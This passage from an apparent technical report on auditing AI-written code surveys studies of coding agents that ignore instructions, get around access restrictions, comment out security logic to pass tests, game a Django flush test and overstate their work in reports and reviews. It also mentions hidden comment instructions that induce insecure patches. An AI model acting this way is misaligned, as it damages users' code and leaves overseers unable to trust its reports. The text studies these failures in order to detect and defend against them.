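*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 confirmed incidents that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. In 221 of them, the agent ignored an explicit instruction or constraint, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. The broken rules were mostly about the agent's own conduct, but some incidents damaged protective code. One agent commented out security logic to get past failing tests, and another deleted a username moderation filter against the user's wishes. People are more likely to report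 dramatic failures, so the counts don't show how common such behavior is.

Zietsman warns that an agent refactoring for readability may remove a guard condition that looks like clutter. Unlike a missing connection, a deleted guard appears in the diff. A gate could require the reviewer to explain, for every condition a change removes or weakens, which invariant depended on it and what now preserves that invariant.

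### Writing the rules down

An invariant is easiest to check when it is written next to the state it protects, along with the assumptions behind it. For the pump, the note might look like this:

```
state      record = deliveries in the last 60 minutes
invariant  sum of amounts in record <= 10 mg
invariant  every delivery in the last 60 minutes is in record
requires   every requested amount >= 0
writers    limiter.allow only
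holds      after a restart, after a clock change, with both modes active
example    10 mg at 10:59, then a 10 mg request at 11:01, delivers 0 mg more
source     hospital dosing protocol
```

An AI reviewer can check the code against these lines one at a time, and tools can automate several of the checks. A code search can find code that makes unauthorized writes, and an assertion can stop the pump if the sum exceeds 10. Property-based tests can check the code against the same lines using many generated sequences of requests, and a machine-checked proof can show that the code satisfies them.

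The worked example matters because a formal rule can itself be wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), models wrote specifications for 110 programs, and 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's. But during the work, the verifier accepted some drafts that were too weak or incorrect, and simple test cases exposed them.

Models can help turn written requirements into conditions of this kind. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), conditions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight real bugs in a well-known collection of Java defects. Recall was low, but the conditions take little effort to write and caught some bugs that an older tool, Daikon, had missed.

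### Rules inferred from faulty code

When nobody has written the rule down, a model can try to infer it from the code, but *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that a specification derived from code or from its behavior may inherit the code's bugs. From the pump agent's limiter, a model could easily infer a limit of 10 mg per clock hour, and the code would satisfy that rule. Inferring rules this way long predates language models. Daikon, for example, runs a program and looks for conditions that always seem to hold.

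Supplying the real requirement as well doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a requirement and a C program without revealing whether the program was correct. 903 of the 1,403 programs were wrong. Some of these passed verification because the model's specification was too weak to expose the bug or described what the faulty code did. For the pump, "never deliver more than the mode requested" would be too weak. More elaborate prompting didn't eliminate either problem.

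Tests can also repeat bugs from the code they are based on. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text but wrongly returned false when they were stored in different ways. A model shown this method wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Tests written from buggy code were more likely to enforce the bug, and less likely to find it, than tests written from the corrected code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which working from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

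Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what each method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This produced fewer tests that enforced the bug and more that found it. Giving the model both the description and the code was not enough. The model still wrote the descriptions from buggy code, though, so they sometimes repeated the error. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reduces this risk by having the model write rules from only a function's name, inputs and documentation. In one example, a conventional checker used these rules to find a real bug.

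Comparing similar pieces of code can also reveal a rule. FLINT found a flaw in a Mattermost plugin because the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked who owned it, while the one for restoring a deleted comment did not. This works only if most of the code is right. If one author agent had written all three functions without the check, comparing them would not have revealed the flaw.

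*LogicScan* (Liu and Li, 2026) takes its rules from mature, widely used smart contracts rather than from the contract under audit. The rules are therefore less likely to share a mistake with the code, but a rule that suits most contracts may not suit the one being audited. For a medical pump, a clinician or safety engineer should confirm any inferred limit before a gate relies on it.

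## Claims that go beyond the evidence

Even when the rule is written correctly, the author agent may claim that its code obeys it without having shown this. The pump agent wrote that its change "guarantees" a maximum of 10 mg in any 60 minutes. That claim covers every possible sequence of events, but the agent's evidence was a few passing tests.

### Why passing tests don't add up to "never"

Call everything that happens to the pump over its life, including requests, restarts and clock changes, a history. The guarantee and a passing test then look like this:

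- Guarantee: in every possible history, D(t − 60, t) ≤ 10 for every moment t.
- Passing test: in one history, the results that the test checked were as expected.

A single bad history disproves the guarantee, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every history or if an argument, such as the induction described earlier, covers the untested ones.

The pump agent's tests established even less, because they checked the amount the limiter grants rather than the amount the pump delivers. A factual description might have read: "The continuous infusion now uses a limiter that resets every clock hour. On-demand doses do not use it. The tests call the limiter directly and stay within one hour." This description reveals both defects, so a reviewer would not approve the change for a pump.

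A test can also pass because of the wrong event. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, the Python web framework. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and the `flush` command sends it immediately. In one part of Django, `flush` did nothing. The test for the fix writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point.

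A Qwen model made every write flush the output but left `flush` itself broken. The test passed, and the agent reported the bug as fixed. The patch failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call to `flush`. It also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no `flush` command, which had worked before the patch. A similar test for the pump would check only that the limiter ran at some point during a session. It would pass because the continuous infusion uses the limiter, even though the button bypasses it.

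Models can also judge a test result correctly but misdescribe it. In a separate experiment, Gao asked two models to interpret records of 16 checks, sometimes with information missing. Of 128 attempts, 122 produced a verdict, all of them correct. But 16 of those responses misreported the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the records supported.

### False claims in work reports

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies these reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The paper defines a claim as unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's own records don't support it.

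For clear examples, the study used cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The study sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes. Some claims fit more than one, so the subtype counts add up to more than 339.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Unfinished work reported as complete (110); behavior promised under conditions the code does not handle (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that a feature works (56) |
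| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong outcome of a check (21); wrong account of the agent's actions (13); wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object, such as a different feature (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

The pump agent's guarantee fits all three subtypes of overstated success. The button is unfinished, the code doesn't handle two doses on either side of 11:00, and tests of the limiter alone are an intermediate result.

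Many of the agents had evidence for a narrower claim than the one they made. One tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run against the previous version.

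These cases were found because a user noticed something wrong, so the percentages may not hold for overclaims in general. False claims about safety are probably underrepresented, because a user is much less likely to encounter a faulty dose limiter than a plugin that hangs.

Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and checked them against the records to estimate how common the problem is. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had more than one. The annotators did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had not tested it. They also left some claims unresolved, so the true share in this sample could be higher. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had opted into logging, and the results may differ for company code.

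Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had earlier examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. That figure is a share of the problems developers raised, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of reports. The two studies also aren't independent, because the 339 disputed claims came from episodes Tang and colleagues identified.

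Problems of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. The increase in share was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, so some of it may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reporting is more common.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting a report only if the agent's own records contradicted it. The study asked coding agents to build new AI agents or improve existing ones. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. In total, 40 reports claimed completion, including these nine. The records contradicted none of the other 21, which admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests that an agent's admission of failure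 deserves more trust than its claim of success.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the agent said its code worked, although the code had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In a third set of tasks, adding features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered products themselves reported outcomes at run time that their own logs or stored data contradicted.

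### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a work report against the session up to that point, including the conversation, the agent's commands and their output. It picks out the claims it can check and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It has no access to anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", and FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

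The researchers compared it with the same model given a plain request to find unfaithful claims. They scored both on 2,356 claims by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here faithful and unfaithful claims, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

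| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector's advantage of about 13 points comes mostly from catching more unfaithful claims. It still misses about one in eight of them. This is somewhat harder to see from the 93.06% figure because most faithful claims are easy to recognize. The researchers also warn that their annotations may contain the same errors as the detector's output.

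The score is weak evidence about safety claims in finished code. The test covered all sorts of claims from ordinary development and has no separate result for safety claims. A claim can also be faithful when the code is dangerous, as when "all tests pass" is a faithful report on the pump but the pump can still deliver an overdose. The detector also depends on the session record, which someone reading a code comment a year later may not have.

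### Descriptions, comments and documentation

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by agents and found a serious mismatch in only 1.7%. Among 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched, the most common problem was claiming changes the agent had not made (45.4%).

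The 1.7% is probably an underestimate. It comes from a simple score based on factors such as the length of the description and whether the change included the types of file the description mentioned. In a validation sample, the score flagged 55% of the mismatches that people had found. It would probably not flag the pump agent's description, which mentions a limiter and tests, because the change contains both.

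Projects accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, or those pull requests may also have had worse code. Descriptions and comments can also sway an AI reviewer's verdict on the code, although the studies discussed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) differ on how strongly.

Comments and documentation matter for longer than a work report because people keep relying on them after the session ends. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a programmer relied on a comment describing behavior that the code did not have. Without a session record, the reviewer has to compare the comment with the code. *CASCADE* (2026) generates tests to find places where documentation and code disagree.

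### When the reviewer overclaims

An AI reviewer can claim in its report to have checked more than it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, three of them code reviews. All of a task's files fit in each model's context window at once.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent saw one line unique to it. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Reviews that it falsely claimed were complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews in which it read at least part of every file.

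The tasks were deliberately demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates will be lower for many everyday reviews. When agents had to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

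Software can use the log of the reviewer's actions to list the files the reviewer didn't read and attach that list to the verdict, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the reviewer's own account of what it read.

### A claim audit, step by step

A claim audit checks what the agent wrote as carefully as the code. It has five steps:

1. Extract each claim. The auditor collects statements about what the agent did, what works and what it verified. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a procedure that starts this way, with summaries, pull request descriptions, commit messages and documentation.
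2. Restate the claim so that it could be false. "The limiter is robust" gives the auditor nothing to check. "After a battery change, the limiter still counts what it granted earlier in the hour" does.
3. Name the evidence that would establish the claim. It helps to do this before looking at the agent's evidence, because a passing test can seem more relevant than it is.
4. Check that the available evidence covers the same version, conditions and scope. Even a label such as "formally verified" may apply to only part of the code.
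5. Mark the claim supported, contradicted or unproved.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a record that makes the fourth step easier. The record stores each piece of evidence with the claim, the item and version it concerns, who or what checked it, the result and the time. Work counts as complete only if every required claim has a passing result for the current version. Where practical, the evidence should come from a different system than the one that made the claim. For example, the auditor would confirm a deployment by querying the running service for its version.

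Suppose the pump agent's description made a third claim, that the limiter keeps its count through a battery change, and cited a restart test that passed. But the agent ran that test before it rewrote how the limiter saves its count.

| Claim | Restated | Evidence needed | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Every test in the project passes on the submitted version | The test log for that version | The log shows that every test passed | Supported |
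| The change "guarantees" the limit | No sequence of events makes the pump deliver more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes, in either mode | An argument that covers every path to the motor and every sequence | Infusions of 10 mg at 10:59 and 10 mg at 11:01 deliver 20 mg in two minutes | Contradicted |
| The limiter keeps its count through a battery change | After a restart, the limiter still counts what it granted earlier in the hour | A restart test on the submitted version | The test passed on an earlier version | Unproved |

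The three results need different responses. The battery claim may well be true, so the next step is to rerun the restart test. For the guarantee, the agent has to fix the code, because deleting the word "guarantees" would make the description more accurate but leave the pump just as dangerous.

An auditor's verdict on a claim can depend on how the auditor words it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a session in which an agent wrote "All tests pass" after only reading and searching files. If the auditor takes this as a claim that the agent ran the tests, a complete log would show that it is false. The claim that the tests pass is only unproved, because they might pass if someone ran them.

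Software can do some of this checking. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked ten fixes that agents had reported in one live system to see whether the code contained the named item and called it where expected. Four of the ten failed. The sample is tiny, but the check takes little effort and would also catch some safety code that nothing calls. It would not catch an option that the program reads and then ignores, like those in the rebuilt `less` program.

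An AI model can carry out the rest of the audit, but its findings need evidence too. *VeeReview* (2026) uses a model to look for evidence of verification in pull requests. Of 77 generated statements that a change added no test, 21 conflicted with the files in the change. The approach in *LEDGER* (2026) is easier for a person to check because it links each claim in an agent's report to the evidence for it, the action that produced that evidence, and any check that validated it.

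The audit's one large gap is that it covers only what the agent chose to claim. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. If the pump agent had written nothing about the limit, an audit of its claims would have found no problem.

### From a claim audit to a safety case

Safety engineers avoid that gap by starting with the claims a system must satisfy. A safety case sets out those claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The broader term, assurance case, can also cover properties such as security. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to several serious accidents, starting with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in Britain in the 1950s. The US Food and Drug Administration strongly recommends that manufacturers submit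 a safety case for any new infusion pump.

Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to attach evidence to, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains. A small part of the pump's safety case might look like this, with the audit's results filled in:

The main claim is that the pump never delivers more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes. This follows if claims 1, 2 and 3 are all true.

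claim 1     Every delivery goes through the limiter.
evidence    a trace of every path to the motor
result      contradicted: the button bypasses the limiter

claim 2     The limiter never grants more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes.
evidence    a proof that covers every operation
result      contradicted: it grants 10 mg at 10:59 and 10 mg at 11:01

claim 3     The motor never delivers more than the limiter grants.
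evidence    measurements on real pumps
result      unproved: nobody has taken the measurements
```

Setting out the argument shows that tests of the limiter could help only with claim 2. It also reveals claim 3, which the agent never mentioned and which code review cannot settle. Measurements can make claim 3 very likely but not certain. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making these cases more rigorous, prefers arguments in which the conclusion must follow from the premises, but allows weaker steps where they are unavoidable.

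*Assurance 2.0* also asks engineers to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the argument, and to record how they dealt with each one. This is meant to counter the tendency to look only for evidence that the system is safe. If the agent fixed the limiter, one defeater for claim 2 would be that someone could set the clock forward and stop the limiter from counting recent doses. Another would be that the evidence covers less than the claim, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists as a ground for doubt.

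AI reviewers could be useful for suggesting defeaters, since each suggestion is specific enough for someone to investigate. If a reviewer or author agent dismisses a defeater, it should have to give its reasons, as *Defeater Cards* recommends, so that a person can check them. The safety case needs the same scrutiny, because an agent can write a convincing argument for a guarantee that the evidence doesn't support.

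## When the reviewer misses the same things as the author

Suppose the pump agent writes a safety case for its limiter and an AI reviewer checks the argument. If the reviewer also takes "any 60 minutes" to mean "each clock hour", it will find the case convincing and miss the error that makes the pump dangerous. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of defect that the author agent tends to make and the reviewer tends to miss. Even a reviewer that catches most defects may miss most of the ones that a particular author makes.

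### Why average miss rates mislead

Let x be a task, such as writing the limiter. Let a(x) be the chance that the author's code for that task has a defect, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer misses such a defect. If the two are independent once we know the task, the chance that a defect gets past both of them is a(x) × m(x). The escape rate is the average of this over all tasks:

escape rate = E[a × m] = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m).

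E is the average over tasks. The covariance, Cov(a, m), is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more on tasks where the author errs more. Multiplying the two average rates omits this term.

In this invented example, a tenth of the tasks are hard for both the author and the reviewer:

| | Share of tasks | Chance of a defect, a | Chance of missing it, m | Escapes, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
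| Routine tasks | 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.50% |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.095 | 0.18 | 4.95% |

Multiplying the share of tasks with a defect (9.5%) by the reviewer's average miss rate (18%) gives an escape rate of 1.71%. The true escape rate is 4.95%, almost three times as high, so the reviewer misses 52% of the actual defects (4.95 / 9.5).

A company would correctly measure the 18% miss rate if it planted one bug in every task and counted how many the reviewer missed. But more than half of the author agent's own defects are in the hard tasks, where the reviewer misses 90%. To discover the 52% miss rate, the company would have to test the reviewer on defects that the author agent made itself.

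This mathematics was first worked out for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and goes with the majority. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such versions tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never speak to each other. When both versions come from the same kind of team, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so the pair never does better than it would if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that work by different methods. The covariance can then be negative, because one method may be strong where the other is weak.

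The same could be true of a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the example missed 19% of defects on routine tasks but only 9% on hard ones. Its average miss rate would still be 18%, but only 14% of the actual defects would escape, instead of 52%. The best reviewer for a given author is therefore one that misses few defects on the tasks where that author makes the most, and it may not have the lowest average miss rate.

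When the author and reviewer are the same model, the escape rate can be higher than the formula suggests, because the two may also make the same choice within a task. Suppose the model misreads the pump's rule half of the time. The author and reviewer will both misread it 25% of the time if their readings are independent, but 50% of the time if some detail of the wording always pushes them toward the same reading. In general, two models that judge the same claims can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). With error rates of 10% and 5%, they would share errors on 0.5% of claims if their errors were independent, but could share them on as many as 5%.

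### Authors that fail alike

The best-known test of N-version programming is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed a 200-case screening test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas the expected number would be 115.36 if the programs failed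 independently.

Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, as happened in 81 of the 146 such pairs where both programs had failures.

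Voting still helped. When the researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer, the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. The first figure is somewhat misleading, though, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting is very good at overriding a single bad program like that one, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs.

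A majority vote among three programs can't remove a mistake that two of them share. Eighteen of the programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each. If they all shared the circle mistake, about 31% of the groups of three would contain at least two of them, and 31.5% actually failed at least once.

Some of the other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles. Adding more programs is a poor way to deal with that kind of failure. A clearer specification or a worked example, like the one with doses at 10:59 and 11:01, would help every author at once.

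Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, whose precise specifications leave less room for shared misreadings. Even so, about 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. That is bad news for safety, because the clock-hour error is an edge-case defect.

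When five programs voted, the share of problems on which every test passed rose from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of that possible gain. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped. No combination of models beat the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone. The best pair, which included GPT-OSS, reached 97%.

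Comparing which tests programs fail can also exaggerate how different the programs are. The researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the 34 had the same underlying mistake.

Studies have also found that language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random from the three wrong answers. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and, even after adjusting for that, for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make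 more similar mistakes.

It isn't clear that this trend holds for code. In the contest problems, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Faulty answer keys may also account for some of the trend in multiple-choice tests. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

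### Reviewers that accept an author's mistakes

These experiments mostly measure how often authors make the same mistakes, but an audit depends on how often a reviewer misses an author's mistake. A model that would write the clock-hour limiter itself might still notice the error in someone else's code, because recognizing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it.

*Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of vulnerable code to the models that had written them and asked the models to look for security problems. A conventional solver had already proved that the code was vulnerable. The models flagged 70 of the 89, or 79%. This suggests that a reviewer running on the same model as the author can catch many of the author's mistakes, though the figure doesn't measure how often the models would also flag secure code.

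Several experiments outside programming suggest that a model has particular trouble with its own errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of questions covering logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Models checked answers from themselves, from related models and from other model families. The researchers calculated how much the share of correct answers would rise if people kept only the answers the checker accepted. The rise was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models.

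Part of the reason may be that modern models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models showed signs of doing so in 96% of their solutions, so the mistakes left in a final answer are ones the model has already missed. The same probably applies to author agents that reread their code before submitting it.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect more carefully. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers from all six. Each model judged every answer in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had given it. The researchers also adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each wrong answer was.

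All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

The judges didn't know who had written the answers, so favoritism is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have misread the image the same way twice. When the researchers asked a model to solve a question again without showing it the wrong answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. A second copy of the author agent, asked to write the code from scratch, could likewise repeat the first copy's mistakes, and comparing the two versions would then miss them.

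A narrower question worked better. The researchers found the smallest visible difference between the accepted answer and an alternative, then asked the model to check only that detail, without showing it either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the correct ones. For the pump, this would mean asking "How much will the limiter allow at 11:01 if it allowed 10 mg at 10:59?" instead of "Is the limiter correct?"

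The problem extends to models that are similar but not identical. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

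There is less evidence about code review. OpenAI found that its reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This could reflect a shared blind spot, or Codex's remaining defects could be harder to find. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined many real reviews but could not test for shared failures, because public records rarely show which model a product uses or which defects a change contained. It proposes planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that run on the same model as the author, a related model or an independent one. That experiment would be more valuable if it also included defects that the author agent produced naturally.

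### A different reviewer or a better one?

The obvious remedy is to have a different company's model review the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest tasks. One model drafted a program. The reviewer, which could not run code, then read the task and the draft and submitted a final version.

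| Author | Reviewer | Tasks solved before review | Tasks solved after review | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped a great deal, but GPT-5.5's review of Claude's made the results worse because it broke 13 working programs. In one case, it replaced a sound method with one that failed the hidden tests. The experiment made such damage more likely by requiring every reviewer to submit a complete program, even when the draft was fine, whereas a reviewer that only comments can't break code directly.

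For an audit, the repairs matter more, because they show which failures the reviewer could catch. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts and 30% of its own, while GPT-5.5 repaired 30% of Claude's and 64% of its own. If diversity were the main factor, each model should have repaired a larger share of the other's failures than of its own, but only Claude did.

A simpler explanation is that Claude, the stronger programmer, failed mostly on tasks that were hard for both models. In three of the four pairings, exactly seven failing drafts remained unrepaired after review, and these may largely be the same tasks. If so, this matches the worked example, where most escapes come from a small group of hard tasks.

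The comparison between reviewers doesn't settle how much diversity helps. Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger model. On Claude's drafts, the weaker GPT-5.5 repaired as many as Claude did, though with only ten failing drafts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from using a different model. Xiang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the final results of the two cross-model pairings.

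Some of the repairs had little to do with programming errors. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading the program. The experiment also provides little evidence about large codebases, where a reviewer has to find the relevant files before it can judge the code.

Gorbett and colleagues help explain why diversity can disappoint. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

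p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both models have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving one model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%.

The researchers compared pairs of open models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, but the same trade-off applies when a company replaces a strong reviewer with a weaker one from a different family.

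Results from mathematics also suggest that a reviewer's strength matters more than whether it is a different model from the author. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in long solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct and could not identify the errors of stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best checkers. Both had the most trouble with errors made by Gemini, so GPT-5 caught its own mistakes more easily than another company's.

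It therefore makes sense to choose a reviewer first for the share of the author agent's real defects it catches, and to run it at an effort setting high enough to find them. Shen and colleagues found that low effort let more wrong patches through. A different model is most likely to find additional defects when it has knowledge the author agent lacks. In Zietsman's fuel-reserve experiment, for example, Gemini caught the swapped values in every run and Claude never did.

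### Leniency toward a model's own code

A model may also judge its own code leniently even when it can see the defect. Many coding tools make this more likely by having the agent review its code in the same conversation where it wrote it.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. A model sometimes rated its patch in the same conversation and sometimes in a new one, where a user presented it for review. In a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a failing one. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch as a follow-up in the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Compared with the new conversation, ratings rose mainly for patches that didn't work.

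The effect was larger in some security tests, where instructions hidden in code comments led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own earlier work. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough if the reviewer can still see the conversation in which it wrote the code. The remedy is to review the code in a new conversation, which takes very little effort.

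A company could easily miss this bias when it tests its reviewer. If the test uses stored patches by other authors, the bias mostly disappears, and the reviewer looks more reliable than it will be on its own work. The test needs to have the model write new code and review it as it would in the finished product.

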